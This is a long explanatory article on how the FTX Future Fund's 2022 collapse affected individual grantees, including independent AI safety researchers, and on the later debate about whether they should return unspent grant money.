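# How the FTX collapse affected independent AI safety researchers and individual grantees

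## How the Future Fund paid individuals, and what stopped in November 2022

The FTX Future Fund was a philanthropic fund that operated from February to November 2022. Its money came from Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, and several of his colleagues. Most of it went to companies, universities and nonprofits, but the fund also paid individuals directly, including some who worked on AI safety. The fund's staff resigned on 10 November 2022, and FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day. Promised grants stopped, and people who had already received money did not know whether they could keep it.

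### AI safety work on a personal grant

AI safety researchers study how to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, especially future systems that could outperform people at most tasks. Much of their work concerns alignment, the problem of getting a system to pursue the aims its developers intend. In 2022, only some AI companies, a few nonprofits and scattered university groups hired people to do this research. Someone who wanted to try it, or who had an idea that none of these employers was pursuing, could instead ask a funder for a few months of living costs. This arrangement suits AI safety better than most sciences because theorists need little besides time and experimenters can rent computing power by the hour.

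The money for such grants came largely from effective altruism (EA), a movement devoted to doing the most good with given resources. Its largest funder of AI safety work at the time was Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving. Many of the grants to individuals came from the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), which was separate from the Future Fund and much smaller. The LTFF also paid for training. *April 2023* (Bergal, 2023), a report on its grants, lists $316,000 for SERI MATS, an eight-week programme that paired promising alignment researchers with mentors.

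At its launch, the FTX Future Fund (2022) planned to give away at least $100 million that year and thought it could in principle give $1 billion. One of its stated aims was to let professionals, academics and students step away from their current work to work on problems that affect humanity's long-term future. When a reader asked whether this meant funding organisations to run such schemes or funding the professionals themselves, staff replied that they were willing to fund a professional who applied directly.

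### The regranting programme

Individuals could apply through an open call, which closed on 21 March 2022 after three weeks. Regranting was a much more important route for small grants. Regrantors, who were part-time outside grantmakers, recommended grants from budgets the fund set for them, without recipients first applying to the fund. When the FTX Future Fund (2022) announced the programme, it had invited a first cohort of 21 regrantors, each with a budget of about $250,000 to a few million dollars to use within roughly six months.

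A grant went through these steps:

1. A regrantor found a person or project worth funding. The fund supplied some basic guidance but expected regrantors to come up with their own ideas and to handle all the communication with the grantee.
2. The regrantor sent the fund a recommendation.
3. Staff checked it, mainly for possible harms, conflicts of interest and consistency with the foundation's charitable and tax status. They did not repeat the regrantor's assessment from scratch.
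4. If staff approved, the fund paid the grantee.

A regrantor's "budget" was the amount they could recommend in grants. The fund held the money until it paid each grant, so if the fund failed, a regrantor who had encouraged someone to start work had no separate money to pay them.

By early April the programme had quickly grown to more than 100 regrantors, some with budgets as low as $100,000. The fund had also added more than 50 people who could recommend grants but had no budget of their own. It set aside over $100 million for the experiment. In a progress report of 30 June, the FTX Future Fund (2022) said that it usually reviewed and approved recommendations within 72 hours, and that more than half of the regrantors had not yet made a grant, while a few very active ones had used up their budgets and received more.

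Several features of the fund's regranting steered money towards people without institutional backing. The fund asked regrantors to find newcomers and help them get started, and warned that it was less likely to approve grants to organisations that EA funders already supported routinely. It also paid regrantors partly by the volume of their grantmaking. It kept regrantors' names private, so a grantee's only link to the fund was often one acquaintance.

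Staff were proud of the fund's speed and illustrated it with a case from biosecurity rather than AI. A regrantor came across a paper on the Biological Weapons Convention by Braden Leach, a law student at Berkeley, and offered to fund him to work on the subject full time. The fund approved the $175,000 grant within 24 hours, in time for Leach to choose it over a pending offer from a law firm. In June 2022 this was a success story, and nothing in it went wrong, but it shows how a fast promise from the fund could lead someone to turn down another job.

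### How many grants went to individuals

By the time of its June report, the fund had made 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million. Regranting accounted for most of the grants but less than a quarter of the money.

| Size of grant | All grants and investments | Regranting only |
|---|---|---|
| Under $50,000 | 119 ($2 million) | 110 ($2 million) |
| $50,000 to $500,000 | 102 ($20 million) | 47 ($7 million) |
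| $500,000 or more | 41 ($109 million) | 11 ($23 million) |
| Total (rounded) | 262 ($132 million) | 168 ($31 million) |

The fund never published a split between individuals and organisations, so any figure for individuals is an estimate. Grant size is a rough guide, though some small grants paid for things like competition prizes. Grants under $50,000 averaged about $17,000 and made up 45% of the total by number but under 2% by value. The fund reported more than 30 regrants for "talent development and career transition", from $1,450 to $175,000, and more than 20 grants of $3,000 to $20,000 for university students to do summer research and study, mainly in AI safety. If the two groups do not overlap, the fund had supported at least 50 individuals by the middle of 2022. AI was the largest area within regranting, with 60 of the 168 grants.

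Names and amounts for some individual grantees survive in a copy of the fund's public grant lists from July 2022, stored online as *ftx grants*. It lists 46 regrants, 17 of them to named people with no institution attached. Those 17 grants ranged from $25,000 to $175,000, with a median of $42,600, and totalled just under $1 million. Six were for AI safety research, at $28,000 to $50,000 each. Thomas Kwa received $37,500 for three months of research, Andi Peng $42,600 for four months of salary and computing, and David Xu $50,000 for six months. The other eleven paid for things such as a podcast, a master's degree in architecture and the memoir of the former head of Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to develop Covid vaccines.

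These figures probably overstate what the typical grantee received. The list includes only 13 regrants below $50,000 and none below $25,000, although the fund had already made 110 regrants below $50,000 by mid-June. Most people with small grants, especially students, therefore do not appear in the public lists. The fund also made larger awards to individuals outside the regranting programme, such as $230,000 to the researcher Peter Hrosso for a project on training language models to make forecasts.

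After the collapse, *Collapse of FTX deprives academics of grants, stokes fears of forced repayment* (Howcroft, 2023) quoted a much higher estimate from an unnamed student grantee, who believed, judging by the numbers in online groups and forums, that hundreds of university students had received $10,000 to $50,000. This is hard to reconcile with the fund's own count of 119 grants under $50,000 to recipients of every kind. The student could still be right if the fund made many small grants after June, or if the groups included people who got FTX money indirectly, through a fellowship or summer school the fund supported. The fund did keep making grants, and *Sam Bankman-Fried pledged billions to charity* (Kahn, 2022) put its awards at $160 million by 1 September, but no breakdown by size exists for those later months. The evidence supports only a rough estimate of between fifty and a few hundred.

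### The resignation and the bankruptcy

The staff's statement appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's main discussion site, on the evening of 10 November in the United States. Some press reports give the date as 11 November, probably because the post's timestamp is 02:04 on the 11th, apparently in universal time. *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried's charity FTX Future Fund have quit* (Reynolds, 2022) reported the news by 8 a.m. New York time on 11 November.

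In *The FTX Future Fund team has resigned*, Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues (2022) told grantees that the team could no longer process grants and that the fund would probably be unable to honour many of its commitments. They had "fundamental questions about the legitimacy and integrity" of the businesses that had funded it. They apologised for the "difficult, painful, and stressful position" that many grantees were in, and gave an email address where they would try to answer questions in a personal capacity. They did not specify which grants were lost or advise grantees on money they had already received.

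FTX filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on 11 November, together with its trading firm Alameda Research and more than a hundred related companies. Five months later, FTX's representatives would not tell Howcroft whether the proceedings included the FTX Foundation, which the fund was part of. The only estimate of the unpaid grants comes from an anonymous person familiar with the matter, quoted in Financial Advisor's *Sam Bankman-Fried’s Red Flags Were Seen in All Corners of His Empire*, who estimated that some $90 million in promised grants would never arrive. That would equal more than half of the $160 million awarded by September.

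### The positions a grantee could be in

The collapse's effect on each grantee depended mostly on how much of the grant had been paid. In the following week, Open Philanthropy invited applications from grantees who were still waiting for some or all of their money, who had money but wanted to set it aside for FTX's creditors, or whose funding had suffered in some other way. Grantees can be divided into four groups by also considering how much they had already spent.

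- Some people had a promise and no money. A doctoral student at Cambridge, for example, had begun his course before his grant arrived. Anyone with a binding agreement might qualify as an unsecured creditor, meaning someone with a claim on the bankrupt company but no collateral. Open Philanthropy's managing counsel, in *Thoughts on legal concerns surrounding the FTX situation* (2022), cautioned that there might be nothing left for such creditors.
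- Others had received their grant and spent part of it. They had some runway, that is, time they could keep going on the money in hand, but only if they were prepared to use it. A forum post titled *Clawbacks* advised grantees to avoid irreversible decisions until the picture was clearer. For somebody living on a grant, paying the rent was an irreversible decision.
- Others had received everything and spent it, perhaps on a summer of research that was already over. Their project was safe. If anyone asked for the money back, however, it would have to come from savings or later earnings.
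- A last group was counting on money that nobody had yet promised them: a renewal, or an onward grant from an organisation that the Future Fund had agreed to support. They had no claim at all.

Grantees in the second and third positions risked a clawback, in which a bankruptcy estate recovers money the company paid out before it failed. Payments made in the 90 days before the filing looked most at risk.

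Grantees had reason to hope for a renewal. The fund's pay for regrantors depended in part on whether it later chose to support the projects they had seeded, so follow-on money was part of the plan. Of the six regrants on the public list that paid unaffiliated individuals for AI safety research, four have a stated length: three months, four months, six months and a summer. A researcher who started on one of those in the middle of 2022 would have been at or near the end of it in November. The list does not give start dates, and these are only a handful of grants, but their lengths suggest that some independent researchers mainly lost their next grant rather than their current one.

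### What an employee had and an individual lacked

An organisation that lost an FTX grant still owed its employees their salaries, and could often pay them for a while from reserves or other donors' money. ProPublica, an investigative newsroom, is a clear example from outside AI, though its $5 million grant was from a different Bankman-Fried foundation. When the later instalments went on hold, its leaders told staff, in an email that Kahn obtained, that they would use other resources to continue the work. For independent researchers, the grant was their salary, so when it stopped they had no employer to keep paying them and often no other funder.

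Legal help was also uneven. Open Philanthropy's counsel described an onslaught of questions, most of which she could not answer, partly because she could advise only her employer. She noted that some of the people asking needed to know whether they could pay rent. A lawyer at an American firm told Howcroft that about a dozen recipients had contacted him, with grants of $100,000 to $2 million. A few hours of a bankruptcy lawyer's time would have used up a noticeable part of a $17,000 grant.

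Institutions also had people who vetted funders before accepting money. The trustees of Our World in Data, a research publisher, turned down the fund's offer of $7.5 million after due diligence. MITRE, an American research organisation, also backed out. Neither would specify why. At the University of California, Irvine, an administrator wrote under the fund's launch announcement that the university had been unable to confirm the FTX Foundation's charitable status, as state tax law and its own policy required. Probably none of these checks would have uncovered fraud at the exchange, but an individual who was approved within three days had no board or grants office to slow the process.

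The contrast between organisations and individuals is weaker when the organisation is small. The fund liked new projects, which often consisted of one or two people. AI Safety Camp, for example, which runs research programmes for newcomers to the field, was due $290,000 that would cover part of its two directors' pay. People running such projects had little more protection than freelancers, and those with staff also had to worry about other people's wages. Some individuals had savings, a university place or a job to go back to. Those who had given up such a fallback because they were counting on the grant had the least protection.

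## People who enrolled, quit a job or moved country before the money was safe

Some grantees started a degree, resigned from a job or moved abroad before their grant had arrived. Only a few of these cases are on public record. The most detailed is that of Korbinian Kettnaker, who began a doctorate in the philosophy of computer science at Cambridge in October 2022.

### Kettnaker's doctorate

Kettnaker had successfully applied to the Future Fund for $158,000 to cover tuition fees of about £27,000 a year and a stipend of £18,000 a year. The money still had not arrived in November, but he told Howcroft that he had expected it in time for his first end-of-term bill. When he saw the news about FTX, he did not at first realise that it affected him.

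His college gave him until 31 January 2023 to find other funding. He found none, so he asked to pause his studies until the end of the academic year and left Cambridge on 1 February. Howcroft describes him as having dropped out, though a pause is less final. No later account of him seems to exist, so it is unclear whether he returned in autumn 2023 with other funding or gave up the doctorate.

The grant would not have paid for Kettnaker's whole doctorate anyway. Fees and stipend came to £45,000 a year, or £180,000 over the four years he expected to take. At the exchange rate in Howcroft's article, $158,000 was worth about £127,000, enough for 2.8 years, which left him roughly £53,000 short. The grant would have lasted four years only if a pound had cost less than 88 cents. At $1.17 to the pound, about the rate in late August 2022, it would have covered almost exactly three years, so it may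 have been a three-year award, but that is a guess from the numbers. If FTX had survived, he would have had until about the summer of 2025 to find the rest, but instead he had to replace the entire sum during his first year.

By the time he left, he had probably also run up about £15,000 in costs that the grant should have covered. That includes about £9,000 for one term, if the university splits its fees evenly over three terms, and £6,000 for four months of living costs at the rate of his stipend. Howcroft does not report who paid.

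He had 81 days between the bankruptcy and the college's deadline, with Christmas in the middle. Universities and research councils usually award doctoral funding in the spring for the following autumn, so a student who needs money in January is between rounds. Open Philanthropy's call for applications, *Open Phil is seeking applications from grantees impacted by recent events*, was one possibility, but it covered only biosecurity, AI risk and building the EA community. It is unclear whether a thesis in the philosophy of computer science would have qualified. Open Philanthropy aimed to answer non-urgent applications within six weeks and warned that some could take longer. Someone who applied in mid-November and was refused six weeks later would have had about a month left to try other funders.

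Kettnaker's timing was unlucky too. The Future Fund was also paying for a new fellowship at the MIT Media Lab. According to *Consider Applying to the Future Fellowship at MIT*, it would have covered a graduate student's tuition and health insurance and paid about $45,000 a year. These terms were at least as generous as Kettnaker's, but the fellowship was for students starting in autumn 2023, and applications were due on 1 December 2022. FTX failed three weeks before that deadline, so applicants lost an opportunity, but nobody had enrolled counting on the money.

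### Academics who already had a salary

Many other grantees worked at universities. From announcements on the fund's website, Howcroft counted at least 20 researchers at leading universities, including Cornell, Princeton, Brown and Cambridge, who had each received more than $100,000. She put the total for university-linked research projects at more than $13 million. That is about a tenth of everything the fund had awarded by June 2022, and many times the roughly $1 million that went to the 17 unaffiliated people on the public list of regrants.

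Some of these researchers probably kept their own income because they held university posts. The university pays a professor's salary, and an outside grant typically pays for other things, such as an assistant, equipment or a term free of teaching. If the grant fails, the professor cancels or shrinks the project and goes on teaching. This is an inference from how universities usually employ people, since Howcroft does not report how any of the 20 coped.

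That protection did not cover everyone at a university. Junior researchers often have contracts that last only as long as the grant behind them. Science's *Crypto company's collapse strands scientists* covered projects in pandemic preparedness, vaccine development and diagnostics that faced severe shortfalls and possible closure, which would leave the people they had hired without work. In philosophy, Daily Nous' *Cryptocurrency Chaos Affects Academic Grants* (2022) noted that the threatened projects were mainly about AI, effective altruism and humanity's long-term prospects. Kettnaker had a university place but no university salary, and because he owed fees, he was in that respect worse off than an independent researcher.

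### Resignations and moves abroad

There is less evidence about people who left jobs. Elizabeth van Nostrand, a freelance researcher who had FTX grants of her own, knew a woman who quit her job and moved to another country, assuming FTX's money would always be there. After the collapse, the woman faced the cost of moving home and re-establishing her life. Van Nostrand mentioned her only briefly, in an argument about which grantees should give money back. She did not give the woman's name, the countries, the size of the grant or the woman's field, so it is unclear whether the woman worked on AI safety.

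Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast at 80,000 Hours, an EA careers advice organisation, clearly believed that there were more people like her. Shortly after the fund's staff resigned, he posted a thread that addressed people who had quit jobs or made life plans on the assumption that FTX would not implode overnight. He told them that it was not their fault, and hoped that other donors could fill the gap for a while. He was well placed to hear of such cases, but he gave no number or examples, and he may only have assumed that such people existed.

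The only detailed first-person account of a disrupted move seems to be that of Markus Amalthea Magnuson, a software developer. He did not work on AI safety. His project, the Altruistic Agency, gave free technical support to EA organisations, about 45 of them in the first half of 2022. In *How the FTX crash damaged the Altruistic Agency*, which he posted in the week of the collapse, he explained how a promised grant had become part of his plans:

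1. Magnuson lived in Amsterdam and decided to turn the project into a nonprofit in Brussels, and to move there himself. Another funder, the EA Infrastructure Fund, paid for the legal work and his time.
2. He chose a type of foundation that needs approval by royal decree in Belgium. This took longer than the alternatives but gave the organisation a more formal status.
3. A Future Fund regrantor, whom he had helped as a client, suggested that he apply for money to hire staff. His proposal was for a full-time developer and a director of operations, with himself as executive director.
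4. The fund approved a grant. To receive it, Magnuson needed the royal decree, then a bank account, and then to complete the fund's checks.
5. On 9 November, while he was still waiting for the decree, he got confirmation that the fund had stopped paying.

He lost his whole budget for the following year and the salary from his own foundation. With the salary went the employment contract he had expected to meet the requirements for living in Belgium. He wrote that he would have to go back to fundraising just to secure his own income.

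Magnuson had chosen Brussels before the FTX regrantor approached him, mainly because of the city's European institutions and the room for an EA community to grow there. He was depending on the grant to fund his stay. In many of the undocumented cases, too, the grant may have been one part of a plan that also depended on other money and other reasons.

He also thought that he had "dodged a bullet", since he had signed no contract and received nothing. The timing supports this. He was working with a legal consultant from July to September, so a type of foundation that was quicker to set up would probably have brought him the money in late summer or autumn. Payments made from 13 August, in the 90 days before the filing, were the most exposed to a clawback. He would then have been paying himself and perhaps two employees with money that the FTX estate might try to recover. Instead, he lost a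 year of funding but owed nothing. An April 2026 copy of Magnuson's forum profile still placed him in Brussels at the Altruistic Agency and said he was looking for funding for several organisations. This suggests that he stayed, though people do not always update such profiles.

Nobody knows how many people were in these positions, and Magnuson wrote that he did not know either. Grantees had good reasons to keep quiet, as anyone who described their grant in public was also telling the estate's lawyers about it. It is also embarrassing to have left a job for a grant that never came. Reporters for an article that Financial Advisor published tried to contact each of the roughly 200 recipients on the fund's website, and many declined an interview or did not reply. The shortage of accounts is therefore weak evidence that such cases were rare.

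For AI safety researchers, the length of the grants is slightly better evidence. The regrants for AI safety work with a stated length ran for three to six months. A person with a permanent job has less reason to resign for three months of funding than for three years, and someone between jobs or degrees has nothing to resign from. Few of these grantees probably made a drastic change such as quitting a job or moving country, though some may have, especially if a regrantor had encouraged them to expect a renewal.

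### The Bahamas fellowships

FTX had its headquarters in the Bahamas and paid for people from the EA movement to come and work there. Its collapse could have stranded some of these visitors. FTX Foundation's *FTX EA Fellowships* (2021) announced the scheme in October 2021, four months before the Future Fund opened. The scheme was for people who already had an EA job or project they could continue from the Bahamas. It offered them travel there and back, housing for up to six months, a shared office and a $10,000 stipend.

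The dates suggest that the first group left before FTX filed for bankruptcy. The foundation planned to take 10 to 25 people, with housing available from January 2022. Caroline Ellison, a senior figure at Alameda Research who answered questions about the scheme, expected visitor numbers to peak between late January and late May. Someone who arrived in January and stayed the full six months would have left in July. Only a fellow who arrived in mid-May or later and stayed the full six months would still have been there at the time of the filing.

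The foundation accepted applications outside the normal schedule and may have held later rounds. In June 2022 a reader asked whether the fellowships were still running and got no reply in the thread. Fellows could therefore have been in the Bahamas in November, but no account by a stranded fellow has been found.

The design of the scheme also limited what a fellow could lose. Several readers understood it as an incentive to do existing work in a new place, rather than as a living. One of them advised people who needed full support to apply to EA Funds and to tell FTX that they were still looking for money. Fellows who had jobs kept them. If FTX had failed halfway through a stay, they would have needed a flight home and somewhere to live, which would have been unpleasant and expensive but would not have ended their careers. Self-employed people and founders had less to fall back on, and Ellison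 named people founding startups as possible fellows.

At the time, some readers worried about the cost of going. One argued that a six-month move is not cheap for many people and that $10,000 might be too little. Another offered to try to reimburse any accepted fellow who could not afford the move, with his own money if necessary. Nobody in this discussion of costs raised the possibility that FTX might run out of money.

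### Which costs people could reverse

People who had committed too early could recover some of what they had given up. A landlord might return a deposit, a university might hold a place, and a former employer might take them back if the post was still empty. They could not recover a visa fee, a term's tuition or two months of lost wages. Other losses were hard to put a monetary value on, such as a job offer they had turned down or a place in a cohort that had gone ahead without them.

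None of the people above published their budgets, so the one below is **invented**. It describes an imaginary researcher who resigned and moved abroad on 1 October 2022 with a promise of $40,000 for six months of work, and who had received none of it by 11 November. She then gives two months' notice on her flat and goes home, and a new tenant takes over for the second month of the notice period.

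| Item (invented figures) | Paid or owed | Recovered | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel and shipping, outward | $2,500 | $0 | $2,500 |
| Visa and paperwork | $1,500 | $0 | $1,500 |
| Deposit on a flat | $3,000 | $3,000 | $0 |
| Furniture, then sold | $1,500 | $500 | $1,000 |
| Rent and food for six weeks | $3,000 | $0 | $3,000 |
| Rent during the notice period | $3,000 | $1,500 | $1,500 |
| Travel and shipping, homeward | $2,500 | $0 | $2,500 |
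| Total | $17,000 | $5,000 | $12,000 |

The move cost her about $9,000, not counting rent and food, which she would have paid for at home too. If her old job paid $5,000 a month after tax and she is out of work for four months in total, she also loses $20,000 in wages. Her total loss is then about $29,000, nearly three-quarters of the grant she never received. A longer job search would soon push the loss above the grant.

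She also has to find most of the $17,000 before any of the $5,000 comes back, because the landlord returns the deposit only after she has left. Someone without savings would have to borrow or ask for help within weeks. Two days after the bankruptcy, *Announcing Nonlinear Emergency Funding* (Woods, Spartz and Spartz, 2022) offered bridge money to grantees in this kind of trouble, but in amounts under $10,000. In this example, that would have paid for the journey home and a month or two of living costs.

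Someone who resigned without moving would have avoided most of the costs in the table, but not the lost wages. Kettnaker's largest cost, by contrast, was the fees.

### Whether these grantees were imprudent

Van Nostrand thought that the woman she described had made a stupid decision, even leaving the fraud aside. There were some public grounds for caution. The FTX Future Fund was less than a year old, and its money came mainly from one man's fortune in a volatile industry. In its June report, the fund gave its main objective for 2022 as "bold and decisive tests of new funding models", and a funder can end a test whenever it likes. After the open call closed in March, the fund added a note to its launch announcement saying that it had no plans to take applications again and did not know if or when it would. These statements gave grantees no promise of a second grant.

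The usual defence is that nobody could have known. Ridge Barker, a partner at the law firm Withers, said in an article carried by Financial Advisor that nonprofits and academics could not be expected to uncover the fraud. Sequoia Capital, Tiger Global and the Ontario Teachers' Pension Plan had vastly greater resources and still invested after significant checks. An individual grantee was less able to detect the fraud than any nonprofit. The economist Tyler Cowen, quoted by Daily Nous, said that hardly anyone associated with the fund saw the risk to the fund itself, although they were as close to it as one could be. He was criticising people who claimed to foresee threats to humanity, but his point also supports the defence of grantees, who were further from the fund and knew less.

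Barker's argument answers only part of the charge. Grantees did not have to suspect fraud to know that their money had not arrived. A crash in crypto prices or Bankman-Fried changing his mind could also have stopped the payments, and both were foreseeable in a general way. Anyone who waited for the money before resigning or enrolling would have avoided at least the early losses, whatever the cause.

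Cambridge admitted Kettnaker for October, and waiting for the money would have meant giving up that start date, perhaps for a year, even though the fund had already awarded the grant. Employees routinely resign once they have a firm offer from a new employer, before the first pay day, and few people call them reckless if the new employer collapses a month later. Grantees who acted on an approved grant behaved in much the same way. They did carry more risk than employees, since a grant usually comes without a notice period, severance pay or unemployment insurance, and a careful person would have allowed for that.

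Magnuson concluded that depending on a few very large donors is fragile and that EA organisations should diversify. This is good advice for an organisation, which can collect money from ten donors and survive the loss of one, but it is harder for an individual to follow. A researcher who needs $40,000 cannot easily ask ten funders for $4,000 each, and funders generally do not want to pay for the same months twice. A second EA funder would also have been less of a safeguard than it appeared. Magnuson called EA funding small and homogenous, and Open Philanthropy expected its funding bar to rise after the collapse, just as FTX's grantees came looking for help.

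Savings would have been a better safeguard. Van Nostrand could stop her FTX project at once because she was used to irregular freelance income and kept savings to cover the gaps. New graduates have rarely had the chance to build up savings, and the fund had asked its regrantors to look for newcomers. Advice to hold six months of expenses in reserve would have been sound, but it would have excluded many of the people the fund most wanted to reach.

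Some of these decisions were therefore imprudent and others were not. Enrolling or resigning on the strength of an approved grant was a normal risk, and the fund could have reduced it more easily than the grantee, by paying before the person had to commit. Resigning from a permanent job and emigrating in the belief that a new funder would keep paying indefinitely was a mistake, and would have been even with an honest donor. Kettnaker took some of both risks, since he had a grant for the first 2.8 years of his doctorate and apparently only a hope of funding for the rest. But the unfunded last year played no part in his leaving Cambridge, because he never received the money for the first year.

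## A freelancer with money left over, and the argument about giving it back

Elizabeth van Nostrand had the opposite problem from Kettnaker, because she still had some of her Future Fund money when the fund failed. Her two grants, made in the summer of 2022, totaled $33,000. They paid for a project outside AI safety to find or train research analysts who could do work like hers, or assistants to help her with it. By November she had spent about 80% of the money on her own salary and on researchers she was trying out, which left roughly $6,600. Her essay *FTX, Golden Geese, and The Widow’s Mite* (2025) seems to be the fullest account by an individual grantee of what to do with leftover money.

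### Why she could stop at once

When van Nostrand heard that FTX was in danger and that the responsible thing was to stop spending its grants, she stopped. Her savings and irregular freelance work made dropping a project routine. Her original project had finished, and before the bankruptcy her regrantor had let her spend the rest of the money on anything reasonable. She may have barely begun any new work, so it is a little unclear how much she had to drop.

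She takes little credit for giving up the $6,600. Her title refers to the Bible story of the widow's mite, in which a poor widow's tiny gift counts for more than the large gifts of the rich because she can spare it least. Van Nostrand thinks that people who judge generosity this way look only at the last step. Her earlier decisions about work and savings made the gift easy, and she thinks any praise belongs to those decisions. In her view, people who still have FTX money but would suffer badly by giving it up should not ruin their lives over it, but they should think about what they could change to make acting well easier.

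This leaves out luck. A student on a first grant could have made every decision as carefully as she did and still had no savings.

### Her emails to the FTX estate

After the bankruptcy, van Nostrand waited for the estate to ask for the money back. She had received her grants too early for the 90-day window in which clawbacks are easiest, but the estate could still have pursued her for two years. She got one email claiming to come from the estate, but some oddities made her suspect a scam. She ignored it, and nobody followed up. Her suspicion was reasonable, since *FTX collapse*, an index of Effective Altruism Forum posts on the subject, lists an October 2023 warning about phishing emails connected with the case.

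The legal deadline passed in November 2024, and for a few more months she did nothing. Everyone she knew was keeping their money and seemed sure this was fine. But she kept imagining explaining the choice to a stranger, and none of her reasons sounded very good. She admits that her discomfort is not a principle she can ask others to follow. She worked out her principles later, while arguing with friends who thought she should keep the money.

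She preferred to repay FTX's customers, and the only way she knew to do that was through the estate, which had an email address for people returning money. She wrote to it for months and got no answer. She then published the essay, partly as a last attempt to get the estate's attention, and gave the estate a month before she would donate the money instead. In her only later note, dated 17 October 2025, she wrote that she had sent the donation. She mentioned no reply, so the estate probably never answered.

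The estate did take money back from others. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, returned its $1.25 million grant, less expenses, according to a 2024 update to ARC's *Funding from FTX* (2022). Van Nostrand offered about half a percent of that sum, after the deadline, and the offer may not have been worth a lawyer's time. In *Process for returning FTX funds announced*, Open Philanthropy's counsel urged grantees to get a written release from further claims in exchange for the money when FTX announced its process for voluntary returns in December 2022. The paperwork for a release could have cost a good part of Van Nostrand's $6,600.

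Her second choice was investigative journalism about crypto. She found only one suitable journalist, who accepted at most $5 a month and had already refused a larger gift from a friend of hers. Her third was to do as much good as possible in an area that the FTX Foundation had not valued, so that the fraud would not have advanced the foundation's aims. That excluded AI risk and pandemics, although she worries about both. Without enthusiasm, she chose Feeding America, a hunger charity where she knew nobody and so could not benefit herself. An AI safety researcher who followed her rule could not give leftover money to AI safety.

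Some people told FTX's victims, in effect, that they had nothing to complain about because the estate could pay every claim with interest. PwC's *Announcement* (2025), a notice from the liquidators of FTX's Bahamian company, put the first payment to smaller customers at about 120% of their claims. Van Nostrand objected that the claims used crypto prices from the time of the bankruptcy, and bitcoin had since risen sixfold. By her figures, a customer with $100 of bitcoin in November 2022 would get $120 for coins now worth $600. She also doubted that the extra 20% would cover inflation and interest, but she was probably too pessimistic. It comes to about 8% a year over the 27 months to February 2025, so customers who had held dollars did reasonably well.

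She does not discuss whether her $6,600 would have reached the customers who did badly. If the estate could already pay all the claims it recognised, extra money might have gone to someone lower in the order of repayment. Her case for giving up the money is therefore stronger than her case for giving it to the estate.

### What she counted as spent

Van Nostrand argues that grantees should give up FTX money they had neither spent nor earned. She compares a prosperous, high-trust economy to a goose that lays golden eggs, and each theft to a small dose of poison. If people could steal whenever they had a good enough reason, the goose would die. Most thieves want the money for themselves, so taking it away usually denies them what they wanted. But she believes that at least some FTX executives sincerely wanted to fund good works, and they would still get what they wanted if grantees spent the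 leftover money on those works. She did not try to repay the other 80% because the economy also depends on people keeping what they have earned.

Van Nostrand could easily have got round this rule by doing one more project and calling the $6,600 earned, since she had a long backlog of projects and permission to spend the money on anything reasonable. She refused because, with such broad permission, any project she picked would have been one FTX had agreed to fund.

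She defines spending broadly. A grantee who had not yet paid tax on the grant could count the tax as spent, because accepting the money had committed them to paying it. (FTX had told her she owed no tax. She now considers this the clearest warning she had, and is ashamed of attributing it to the usual messiness of EA.) The woman who had moved to another country could also count the cost of moving home.

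One forum reader of the essay wanted a more generous definition for individuals than for nonprofits. Somebody who works on a grant gives up time they could have sold to another client. A cancer charity that spends a fraudster's $500,000 on cancer research gives up much less, since funding that research is its purpose. This is a good argument for independent researchers, whose grants were largely pay.

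### The demand that grantees return everything

The argument about returning the money had begun almost three years earlier, on the day of the bankruptcy. The harshest demand came on 28 November 2022 from a forum user called Thurgood, who had no connection with EA or FTX. Thurgood wanted every grantee to return all of their FTX money to the estate, and accused grantees of asking only whether the law could force them to pay, as if having no legal obligation would mean they had no moral one.

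Thurgood compared grantees to a passer-by who asks a running man for money and catches the wallet he throws. The wallet's owner then arrives with a crowd and says the man has just robbed him. The passer-by did not know the wallet was stolen when he caught it, but now he does, and he should give it back.

Forum readers disliked the post. *FTX collapse* gives its score as minus one, while a post from 12 November that took nearly the opposite view has 466. The scores are poor evidence of who was right, because many of the readers had FTX grants or had friends who did.

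The popular post was *IMPCO, don't injure yourself by returning FTXFF money for services you already provided* (2022; IMPCO stands for "in my possibly contrarian opinion"), by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and influential writer on the dangers of AI. He compared grantees to FTX's electricity company and to a plumber who had worked on its building. Nobody expects either of them to return their fees. He saw no reason why people who sell good works should have a weaker claim to their pay, and suspected that critics picked on them because they were more likely to feel guilty than a stadium owner who had sold FTX the naming rights.

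A commenter under Thurgood's post made a similar point using the example of a mechanic. A thief pays the mechanic $3,000 of stolen money to repair a car, then crashes it and dies penniless. Either the mechanic or the theft victim must lose $3,000. The commenter thought it should be the victim, because workers need to be confident of keeping fair wages for work they have done. Thurgood objected that a grant is a gift, since the donor gets no economic benefit from it. The commenter replied that the grantee's loss was what mattered. That seems right, because a researcher who spent the summer working on an FTX grant could not get that time back, whether or not FTX had gained anything from the work.

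In other replies, people argued that the collapse had also harmed grantees who had quit their jobs for an FTX grant, since they now had neither the job nor the funding. They added that most grantees would get into financial trouble if they tried to repay money they had spent. Thurgood did not accept that grantees were victims at all, but conceded that returning money already spent, though ideal, was unrealistic and too much to ask. From then on, Thurgood demanded only the return of unspent money. Van Nostrand later made nearly the same distinction between spent and unspent money.

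### Whether grantees could keep what they had not spent

Some people thought that grantees should keep unspent money too. On 11 November, *Under what conditions should FTX grantees voluntarily return their grants?* (sawyer, 2022) asked when returning a grant would be right even if the law did not require it. Brad West, one of the first to answer, thought that grantees should return only what the law required. West argued that the money would do far more good in their hands than in those of the average FTX victim, and that defunding important work without a legal reason would itself be wrong. Another commenter, Ruby, replied that this reasoning was not too different from what could lead someone to commit the fraud. West saw a clear difference, because fraud destroys trust and an innocent grantee who keeps a grant does not.

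West's distinction does not answer Jason, a commenter in the same thread, who argued that someone given a stolen car may not keep it just because he would get more use out of it. Jason also asked whether EA members who were content to let a depositor's savings fall to $50,000 for the sake of their projects had first cut their own savings to that amount. Under Thurgood's post, a commenter added that a grantee's wish to carry on with work they cared about was not in the same category as a depositor's wish to recover stolen money. The commenter also asked whether EA members would be as lenient if FTX had given the grants to opera singers. There seems to be no good reason for the answer to depend on the cause. West could reply that good uses matter more than bad ones, but then he would be asking depositors to make a donation they never agreed to.

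Another defence was that the sums were too small to matter. The foundation had given away about $140 million and customers were missing about $8 billion, so even full repayment would have covered less than 2% of the shortfall. But customers would still have benefited from partial compensation, and every small recipient could use the same excuse to keep the money.

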